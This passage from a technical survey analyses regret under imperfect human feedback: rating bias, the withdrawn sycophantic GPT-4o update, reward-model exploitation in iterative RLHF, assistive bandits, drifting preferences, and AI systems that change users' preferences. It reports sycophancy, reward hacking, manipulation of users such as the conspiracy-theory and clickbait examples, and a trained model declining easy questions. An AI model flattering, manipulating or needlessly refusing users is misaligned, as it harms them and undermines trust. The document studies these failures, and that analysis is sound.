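The simulated test user corrects every violation on her list, so the experiments don't measure how far edit cost and true loss diverge when users overlook errors during use. Missing corrections in the weak user's logs did hurt training. An agent that imitated the strong user's edited summaries reduced the cumulative cost from 189 to 108, but one that imitated the weak user's reduced it only to 186. The weak user's edited text still contained much of what she disliked, and the agent learned to reproduce it.

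### Random errors and persistent bias

Random mistakes slow learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user in the running example picks a worked example over a brief answer 57% of the time. If she also presses the wrong button in a random 20% of comparisons, the figure falls to about 54%. The agent then needs nearly three times as many comparisons to tell the styles apart, but it can still find the better style because that style still wins more often.

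When feedback has a persistent bias, the agent learns the wrong answer. Suppose feedback favors the worse option in 3% of situations, and choosing that option causes a loss of 1 each time. For example, people might approve of a confident answer to a tax question when a more cautious answer would be correct. An agent that learns perfectly from this feedback chooses the worse option in every such situation, for a true loss of 0.03T over T rounds. The feedback shows no loss in these rounds because the agent chose the option that people approved of.

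Suppose also that the agent's regret, as calculated from the feedback, grows as √T.

| Rounds | Regret calculated from feedback | Additional true loss from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The developer's calculated average regret per round falls toward zero, but the true average stays above 0.03. The hidden loss exceeds the measured loss after about 1,100 rounds. In the affected situations, an agent that ignored the feedback and chose by coin toss would lose half as much as one that learned from the feedback.

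To estimate the hidden loss, the developer needs a second source of evidence that doesn't share the bias, such as experts who check a random sample of rounds. If the experts check 100 rounds, they have about a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If they check 1,000, they can estimate the loss per round to within about 0.01. This works only if the experts can recognize wrong answers that users accepted.

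### Approval ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case of misleading approval in a deployed system. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

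The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favor agreeable responses. Its early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces the company's first statement, says the company erred because it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

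The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it, and the company's offline evaluations generally looked good too. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

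OpenAI's decision to release the model relied on the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers they approved of were good for them. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they gave OpenAI some evidence that did not come from users' approval.

The account is weaker evidence about the size of the loss or its exact cause, because OpenAI did not estimate how many conversations were affected or how badly, or separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode does show that a model test users like can fall so far short of OpenAI's own standard for good behavior that the company withdraws it.

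### Adding more judges

A developer might hope to reduce bias by asking several people, or several AI models, to judge each response. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove how much this can help. In each of K episodes, the agent carries out a task, a fixed reference policy carries out the same task, and M sources each say which attempt was better. (K counts rounds here, not options.) An ideal judge would prefer the agent's attempt with probability p*ₖ in episode k, while source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. The budget ω limits each source's total deviation from the ideal:

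Σₖ |pₖᵐ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω, for every source m.

Regret uses the ideal judge's preferences. It adds up, over the K episodes, how much more often that judge would prefer the best policy's attempt to the reference attempt than the agent's. When the agent already knows how its actions affect the environment, Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most on the order of

√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of features in the reward. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of the larger of the two terms. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, the bounds are:

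| Sources (M) | Random error, √(K/M) | Total with ω = 20 | Total with ω = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 400 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 350 |
| 25 | 20 | 40 | 320 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 310 |

Additional judges reduce the random error but not the bias. They are worth little once ω is larger than √(K/M).

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses an example in which the ideal judge prefers one of two options to the reference 53% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source answers at random. Each source deviates by 0.03 when the agent plays the better option and by 0 when it plays the other, so its total deviation over 10,000 episodes is at most 300. The answers contain no information about which option is better, no matter how many sources there are. If each option is equally likely to be the better one, any agent plays the worse one half the time on average and has an expected regret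 of 150.

If the budget ω is proportional to K, this argument gives linear regret. In the tax example, if an ideal judge would always reject the confident answer and users always approve of it, then in 3% of episodes their feedback differs from the judge's by 1, so ω is 0.03K.

The assumption that the budget grows more slowly than K is demanding. With K = 10,000 and ω = 20, each source's preference probabilities must be within 0.2 percentage points of the ideal on average, across whatever attempts the agent chooses to show. A judge with a fixed bias doesn't meet this condition over long horizons, because the agent can keep producing the kind of attempt she misjudges. For fixed biases, the theorem mainly proves that adding judges can't make regret sublinear.

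Regret also depends on how the agent combines the labels. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic agent that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased has regret on the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With ω = 20, that is 2,000 instead of the 30 to 120 in the table. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons unlike the ones it already has, since a wrong label there can shift the estimate a lot when there is little other evidence to contradict it.

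The developer has to give the algorithm an upper limit on ω but can't check that limit from the labels alone, because nobody observes the ideal judge. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default. If the true ω exceeds the chosen limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

If the agent must also learn how its actions affect the environment, the bound gains a term on the order of √(H²d³K), for H steps per episode and d features describing the environment. Adding judges doesn't reduce this term because they all watch the same attempt. With five steps, 10 features and a million episodes, the term is about 158,000. If the reward also has 10 features, the random-error term for four judges is 5,000.

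Shi and colleagues' results are purely theoretical. They count every departure from the ideal judge as an error, even when two sources of feedback disagree because their preferences differ, and they leave such differences between users to future work.

### Regret as a model of human judgment

Even careful answers can mislead an agent that misunderstands what people are judging. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use "regret" for something a person might judge when comparing two short segments of behavior. They use it to explain the feedback, not to measure the agent's losses.

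The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward within each segment, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They propose that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behavior. If actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would earn from that situation onward. The regret model puts differences in this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret preferred.

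Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for every step and is five steps from its destination. In one segment it takes two steps toward the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away.

| Segment | Sum of rewards | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps toward | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, while the regret model predicts they will choose the first about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher reward so far, but most people would probably say the second was driving better.

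If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner mistakes the quality of a decision for its immediate reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that the learned reward is then equivalent to the optimal advantage function, which gives the total reward an action loses compared with the best action. For the robot, a step toward the destination gets a reward of 0 and a step away gets −2, because the robot has to take another step to return. A robot that maximizes this reward still takes the shortest route.

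The mistake can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a new door opens behind the robot, giving it a two-step route to the destination. The true reward is −2 for this route and −5 for the old one. But the learned reward is still −2 for the new route's first step, which used to lead away from the destination, and 0 for the whole old route. Even if the learned reward for the step through the door is 0, the robot keeps to the old route and loses 3 units of true reward on every delivery. Over 1,000 deliveries without new feedback, its regret from this mistake is 3,000.

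A learner can also make the opposite mistake by assuming the regret model when people judge by partial return. These people would choose each of the robot's two segments half the time, so the learner would wrongly conclude that walking away from the destination is as good a decision as walking toward it.

The partial return model can also fail when people do judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one if tasks can vary in length. For example, if no compared segment reaches the destination and all segments are equally long, a reward of +1 per step fits the choices just as well as a reward of −1. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a bandit, but a robot that maximizes the +1 reward will never complete its delivery, and its regret will grow with every step. Under the regret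 model, unlimited comparisons of all possible segments do identify a reward with the true optimal policies.

The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a small grid world in which every action has a predictable result. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of segments in this world, and the regret model predicted those comparisons better than partial return did. The rewards they learned with the regret model also led to policies that served people's interests better.

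The grid world is a favorable case for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognize good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic where people have little expertise. A user who asks for tax advice, for example, may not know what the best answer is. People may also judge a decision by its outcome. If someone buys an overpriced lottery ticket and wins, the purchase is still a mistake under the regret model, but a person who sees the prize may approve of it.

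A developer can also try to change how people answer, for example by training them to judge segments by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that after such training, even a learner that assumed partial return recovered rewards that led to good performance. The paper suggests that the proof about advantage functions may explain this result. Assuming the wrong preference model can therefore be harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where people made their judgments.

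### When the policy shapes its own training data

In repeated RLHF, the agent's responses determine which comparisons the next reward model is trained on. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error. Training a policy to maximize this score therefore moves it toward responses that the reward model overrates as well as toward good ones. New feedback on the overrated responses may correct the error, but by then the policy may have moved toward other overrated responses.

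Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. They say that retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits, but in their own step-by-step account, the policy moves from one error to the next. With accurate feedback, retraining should lower the score of an overrated response. The error is more likely to persist if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward or forgets earlier data.

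Their proposed remedy makes the policy take the next retraining into account. They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. The ordinary update maximizes the current reward model's score and ignores how the response will change that model. The full calculation adds a term for this effect. In its simplest approximate form, the term for a response is

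−(score − true reward) × sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the squared length of the score's gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Suppose one response has a score of 8 but a true reward of 5, and another has a score and a true reward of 7. With a sensitivity of 4 and a weight of 0.1 on the correction, the first response's score falls by 1.2 to 6.8, and the policy prefers the second.

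This form requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have, so Gauthier and colleagues also test a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update. If the model has just lowered its estimates for certain responses, the policy treats similar scores as probably still too high.

In the main simulation, a policy chose points in a 10-dimensional space with a known true reward. Under ordinary training, the policy first moved toward the best point, then drifted away. The corrected policy, which had access to the true reward, came close to the best point. If a policy settles away from the best point, its cumulative regret grows linearly.

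In further tests, ordinary training largely avoided the collapse without the correction when either the reward model was larger or the system kept all earlier data instead of only a recent sample. These results suggest that the limited reward model and the discarded data were important causes of the collapse. They also help explain why the collapse does not contradict the regret bounds for repeated training, which assume that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions and that the system keeps fitting them to all its comparisons.

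Gauthier and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for 500 steps and compared its answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Another language model judged the answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with known true reward, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
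| Correction with estimated error, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The second result is the relevant one for a developer who doesn't know the true reward, but it is weak. Its reported p-value of 0.029 reflects variation between questions, not between training runs, and all training used one random seed. The judge also had instructions to penalize confident false statements, which favors a model that declines to answer. In the published examples, the model with the stronger correction sometimes declined easy questions, including one whose answer was the United Arab Emirates.

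The "true reward" in this experiment measured how likely a response's words were under a frozen copy of the model from before training. Some of the benefit of the stronger correction may therefore have come from keeping the trained model close to its starting point. The comparisons included only the three trained versions, so they don't show whether any was better than the original model.

Both corrections also depend on the accuracy of the feedback. With real users, the reward model learns from their judgments, so a correction based on its updates only estimates how those judgments will change it. If users keep approving of confident but wrong tax advice, the reward model eventually predicts their approval and its predictions stop changing. The estimated correction then falls to zero, and the policy continues to give the wrong advice.

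## Preferences that change or are still being learned

Every calculation of regret so far assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, even if her feedback about them is unreliable. Suppose a user who always asked for worked examples starts asking for brief answers. She may have tried brief answers and found that they suit her. She may have learned the subject well enough that she no longer needs the steps. Or the assistant may have repeatedly reassured her that the steps don't matter, until she stopped expecting to understand them.

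A user's requests look the same in three cases that call for different comparators. If she is discovering what she likes, the best option never changes, so ordinary regret still applies. If her needs change on their own, the comparator has to change with them. If the assistant changed what she wants, someone has to decide whether her old or new preferences count.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

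The assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues models a person who is still discovering her preferences. She doesn't know at the start how good the options are, and she bases each request on the options she has received and how well they served her. The robot sees her requests but never her rewards. Regret is measured for the team, using the same formula as in an ordinary bandit, and depends on the option the robot carries out, whatever she asked for. A bad request adds nothing to regret if the robot overrides it with the best option.

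If the user already knows what she likes and only makes random mistakes, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often. Suppose she asks for worked examples 70% of the time and brief answers 30% of the time, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that, in this case, limits the expected regret to 0.3/(√0.7 − √0.3)², or about 3.6, however long the robot runs.

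The same robot can have linear regret if she is still learning her own preferences. Suppose she knows that brief answers are worth 0.5, has never seen a worked example, and always asks for the style with the better average so far. She tries a worked example first. There is a 20% chance that it doesn't help her, in which case its average is 0 and she asks for a brief answer next. If the robot breaks ties in favor of her latest request, it gives her one. Brief answers soon become her most frequent request, so she never sees another worked example. Over 10,000 rounds, this mistake alone adds about 600 to expected regret.

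Random slips cancel out over many requests, but here one piece of bad luck determines all her later requests. The robot can prevent this by giving her each style unasked, at longer and longer intervals. After she has received enough worked examples, her average for them approaches 0.8 and she starts to request them. Chan and colleagues prove that this makes average regret go to zero for any person who most often asks for the option with the best record so far.

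A person who learns badly on her own can be easier to help than one who learns well. The "win-stay, lose-shift" user described earlier has a regret of about 857 over 10,000 rounds when she acts alone. But a robot helping her can infer from each request exactly how the last answer went, because she asks for another worked example if the last one helped and for a brief answer if it didn't. The robot can therefore use her requests only as reports of the reward and choose its answers with any standard bandit algorithm. Lai and Robbins' formula then gives a long-run regret of about 12 over the same 10,000 rounds.

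More generally, if the robot chooses among N options and is to pick a wrong one at most a fraction f of the time, the requests must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

### What happens when the robot assumes she already knows

To test these ideas, Chan and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of 50 rounds each, with four options whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They used five learning rules in place of a person and trained a neural network to act as the robot for each rule. They used the simulated rewards to train the robot, but during the test it received only the requests and its own past choices.

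The win-stay, lose-shift person had an average regret of 3.5 with a robot trained to help her, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner, which used the Gittins index. Chan and colleagues also trained a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option and made only random mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learned | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumed she already knew |
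|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with some random choices (epsilon-greedy) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper confidence rule with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with help based on the wrong assumption than with no help. For the win-stay, lose-shift learner, the wrong assumption led to more than twice as much regret as the right one. Even with the right assumption, the Gittins learner did slightly worse than she did alone. This loss comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have matched her unaided performance by granting every request.

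Another version of the experiment suggests why it does harm to assume that a person already knows her preferences. In each round, the robot could either pick an option itself or let the person pick. The robot that modeled her as still learning first tried the options for her, then watched what she chose, and then picked what looked best. The robot that modeled her as already knowing her preferences skipped the first stage, so she chose with less experience of the options.

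A designer doesn't need a perfect model of how someone learns. The robot trained for the epsilon-greedy learner also helped the other three learners that left room for improvement. But every robot trained for a different learner made the epsilon-greedy learner worse off. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, who probably don't learn by any of the five rules, so the experiment shows that the assumption can do harm but not how much it does in practice.

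### Dynamic regret

When preferences change by themselves, the best single option can be a poor standard for measuring regret. Suppose one of two options earns 1 per round and the other earns 0, and these rewards swap after round 500 of 1,000. An agent that starts with the right option but switches 50 rounds late earns 950, while using either option throughout would have earned 500.

Dynamic regret uses the best option in each round as the comparator:

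Σₜ (μₜ* − μₜ(aₜ)),

where μₜ is the average reward in round t and μₜ* is the highest average in that round. According to *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025), Martin Zinkevich introduced the measure in 2003. It equals ordinary regret if the best option never changes.

| Agent | Total reward | Regret against the best fixed option | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at once | 1,000 | −500 | 0 |
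| Switches 50 rounds late | 950 | −450 | 50 |
| Never switches | 500 | 0 | 500 |

By the fixed standard, an agent that gives the user the wrong option for half the run has no regret. Dynamic regret counts this loss, but it is much harder to keep low. If a coin toss decided before every round which option was better, any agent would be wrong about half the time and have a dynamic regret of about 500. Guarantees of sublinear dynamic regret therefore require a limit on how much preferences change.

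### How much change an agent can follow

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study the dueling bandit when the person's preferences change. If her preferences stay constant within each of S stretches, and the agent knows S, its dynamic regret over T rounds with K options is at most on the order of √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case.

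An agent would achieve this rate by starting afresh after every change. The S stretches between changes last T/S rounds on average, and each adds regret on the order of √(KT/S), for a total on the order of √(SKT). In practice, the agent doesn't know when preferences will change, so it has to keep some chance of choosing options that recently did badly. Saha and Gupta's algorithm does this by adding a small amount to every option's weight after each round.

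Without knowing S, their algorithm has a bound on the order of S√(KT). Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, reduce the dependence on S again. Their algorithm drops options that do badly but brings them back for test periods of random length, and it starts over once it has ruled out every option. Its regret is at most on the order of K√(ST), even though it doesn't know S. For 10 options and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms:

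| Stretches (S) | S known | S unknown, Saha and Gupta | S unknown, Kleine Buening and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 32,000 | 320,000 | 100,000 |

The full bound for the ANACONDA algorithm contains a factor of log³ T, which is about 2,600 at a million rounds. With 10 stretches, the bound falls below the highest possible loss only after about two trillion rounds, even if its unstated constant is 1.

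Kleine Buening and Saha also count fewer changes, since their S increases only when the best option changes. In one of their examples, option A always beats B and C 55% of the time, but B and C swap places in every round. Counting all preference changes gives nearly one per round, which makes a bound based on that count useless. S never increases in this example because A is always the best option. But they assume that every round has a Condorcet winner.

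Even the best of these bounds is sublinear only if changes become rarer as the horizon grows. If a user's favorite of 10 options changes once every 1,000 rounds, S is T/1,000 and √(SKT) is 0.1 × T. The matching lower bound is also linear, so when tastes keep changing at a steady rate, a designer may be able to keep the average loss per round small, but in the worst case it never goes to zero.

Preferences can also drift gradually. Saha and Gupta measure drift by V, the sum over rounds of the largest change in any preference probability. An agent can divide the run into blocks of B rounds and learn afresh in each. Learning then adds about T√(K/B) to the total regret, and treating preferences as constant within a block adds at most about BV. With the best block length, the total regret is on the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is the best possible rate.

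Suppose the share of comparisons in which a user prefers brief answers to worked examples rises steadily from 43% to 57% over a million rounds, so V is 0.14. The bound is then about 6,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that ignored the drift and always showed worked examples would have dynamic regret of about 17,500.

An agent shouldn't start over because of changes that are too brief or too slight to matter. Kleine Buening and Saha prove a version of their bound that doesn't count such changes, but only for preferences with a consistent structure, such as those that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A proof in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) helps explain the restriction. In the kind of case it uses, a coin toss before each round decides whether the user ranks three options 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. The top option always beats the bottom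 one but beats option 2 only slightly more than half the time, so an agent that always showed option 2 would lose almost nothing. But over many rounds, each option wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so the agent can't discover that option 2 is the safe choice.

*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) covers options described by features, with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Its regret bound has the best possible dependence on the horizon and the amount of drift, up to logarithmic factors. This result also requires the agent to know an upper limit on the drift in advance.

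Saha and Gupta ran simulations with randomly drifting preferences and up to a million rounds, and the results agree with their predicted growth rates for regret. But an older algorithm with no guarantee of low dynamic regret did nearly as well under gradual drift, so these problems were probably much easier than the worst case.

### Personal assistants whose users change their minds

A language-model assistant can follow a change much faster if the user tells it what she now wants. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a project at Meta, Liang, Kruk and colleagues give the assistant a written memory of each user's preferences. If an instruction is ambiguous and the memory doesn't help, the assistant asks a question before acting. If it acts wrongly, the user corrects it, and it revises the memory. For example, if it brings a user the cola she used to prefer and she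 says she now likes lemonade best, it replaces the old note.

They count each wrong action as a loss of 1. Their comparator always knows the user's current preferences and never makes a mistake, so dynamic regret is simply the number of mistakes. They prove that it is at most on the order of

S + γ × T × m^(−k),

where S is here the number of times preferences change, γ is the share of rounds in which the instruction is ambiguous, and k is the number of questions the assistant asks in such a round, each with m equally likely answers.

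If 20% of 1,000 rounds are ambiguous and each question has three possible answers, asking two questions per ambiguous round leaves at most about 22 mistakes, and asking seven leaves at most about 0.1. But asking seven questions in each of the 200 ambiguous rounds adds up to 1,400 questions, which this definition of regret doesn't count. If a question bothered the user one tenth as much as a mistake, the total loss would be at most about 62 with two questions per ambiguous round and about 140 with seven.

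Regret is much lower than in the dueling bandit because the theorem assumes much better feedback. It assumes that the user always notices a mistake and that one correction reveals the right action, whereas a comparison in the dueling bandit provides only one piece of noisy evidence. Total regret would be higher if users overlooked some errors, such as mistakes in an email draft.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an assistant without corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to T once preferences change. The proof assumes the assistant asks questions only when it is uncertain. An assistant that rechecked an old preference every 1,000 rounds would ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds and, with ten changes, make at most about 10,000 mistakes. Sublinear regret is possible without corrections, though corrections are far more efficient than rechecking.

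The experiments simulated 40 users of a robot that fetched and placed objects in homes and offices, and 20 shoppers for whom an assistant chose products. In both settings, the system first learned each user's preferences and was then tested without feedback. The experimenters then replaced every user's preferences, let the system learn again, and tested it again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it completed correctly.

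| Assistant | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot setting, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it relied on its outdated notes and so rarely asked. The shopping results are less clear, because the same kind of assistant improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. The robot without a memory also did better after the change, which suggests that the new preferences in the robot setting were easier to guess.

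In the robot setting, the assistant that asked first and also learned from corrections was only half a percentage point ahead of the one that learned from corrections alone in the second test, well within the margin of error. The advantage of asking first appears mainly during learning, so the two tests alone don't show most of it. Liang and colleagues track the average cumulative personalization error, the mean error rate over all learning iterations so far. If an assistant gets 60%, 30% and 15% of tasks wrong in three successive iterations, the measure is 60%, then 45%, then 35%. This is dynamic regret per task, and it was lowest for the assistant that did both.

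The measure still leaves out the effort of answering questions. Liang and colleagues report separately how many tasks involved any feedback, but a task with five questions counts the same as a task with one. Preferences also changed all at once between two phases, so the results provide little evidence about gradual drift.

### When the agent changes what the person wants

Dynamic regret treats changes in preferences as events the agent has to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that cause the changes. In their model, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The agent's actions can move the person from one state to another. They count the agent as influencing the person if her states develop differently than they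 would have if the agent had done nothing.

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, he values being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose he values being shown nothing at 0 in either state, and the system runs for ten rounds.

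| Standard | Regret if the system always shows conspiracies | Regret if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 1,000 | 0 |
| His current preferences, against the best action in each round | 100 | 0 |
| His current preferences, against the best policy for the whole run | 0 | 800 |
| His final preferences, against the best policy for the whole run | 0 | 1,000 |

The system has made Bob easier to please. It has no regret when judged by his new preferences, because it chose the best action in every round, but it loses 100 in every round when judged by his old ones. Dynamic regret counts only the first exposure, because the comparator starts each later round with Bob as the system has already changed him. Similarly, an agent that had already pressed the fatal button had no further regret against the best action still open to it.

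Comparing whole policies by Bob's current preferences is worse still. The best policy by that standard turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so a system that leaves him alone has a regret of 800. A developer who tried to reduce this regret would be training the system to manipulate him.

Planning over shorter periods can remove this incentive, since influencing Bob benefits the system only from the third round. But it can create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

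### Whose preferences count

A system can have zero regret under all of a person's possible preferences only if a single policy is best under every one of them. No policy is best under Bob's preferences in both of his states, so a developer has to choose a standard for measuring regret. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the person's initial, current, final and reflectively endorsed preferences.

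A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains a system to maximize it may be using the person's **initial preferences** as the standard. Under this standard, the system gains nothing by changing how the person will judge it later, but it can lock people into views they would have left behind. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard keeps him one and turns him back if he changes his mind. Asking him again doesn't necessarily help, since by then he may want to stay as he is.

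The initial standard can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him into a life he then hates, and keeps him there because his earlier self wanted it.

**Current preferences.** This standard counts how the person feels in each round, as a recommender system does when it learns from clicks. The argument for it is that the person living through a moment should judge it. The objection is that it can give the system an incentive to change the person's preferences, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states, where the change is permanent and actions have predictable results. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward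 after the change than under any policy that avoids it, the best policy over a long enough horizon always causes the change.

One reason to judge a system by a person's **final preferences** is that people often understand their choices better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF resembles this approach, because people rate a response after reading it. But the approach ignores any objections the person had before their preferences changed. It rewards influencing Bob even if the system acts only once, because he judges the action after it has changed his preferences and then approves of it.

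A developer could instead use **reflectively endorsed preferences**, the ones a person would have if she knew more and had thought carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is one such proposal. Under this standard, the influence on Bob could count as wrong, while a good teacher could still change a student's mind. But nobody observes these preferences, so someone has to decide what they are. Bob's numbers alone aren't enough to decide this, because a different story with the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable. Even if the developer targets the right preferences, the best policy may lead the person away from them, as happened to the poet.

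The choice also affects the robot that helps someone discover what she likes. When the robot gives her a worked example she didn't ask for, it changes her beliefs, which counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition. Most people would call that help, because she learns something true about an option whose value to her stays the same. Ordinary regret in the assistive bandit reflects this judgment because it measures every choice against her fixed true rewards.

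Other standards are meant to limit the system's influence directly. One measures the system against the preferences the person would have developed without it, and another allows only policies that leave that development unchanged. Using either standard means giving up improvements that the person might welcome, such as those from a therapy or teaching program. Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that permits influence if the system does at least as well as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

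Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which assume that the developer knows every possible preference and how each action changes it. The examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help each other acceptably without settling which of a person's changing preferences should count.
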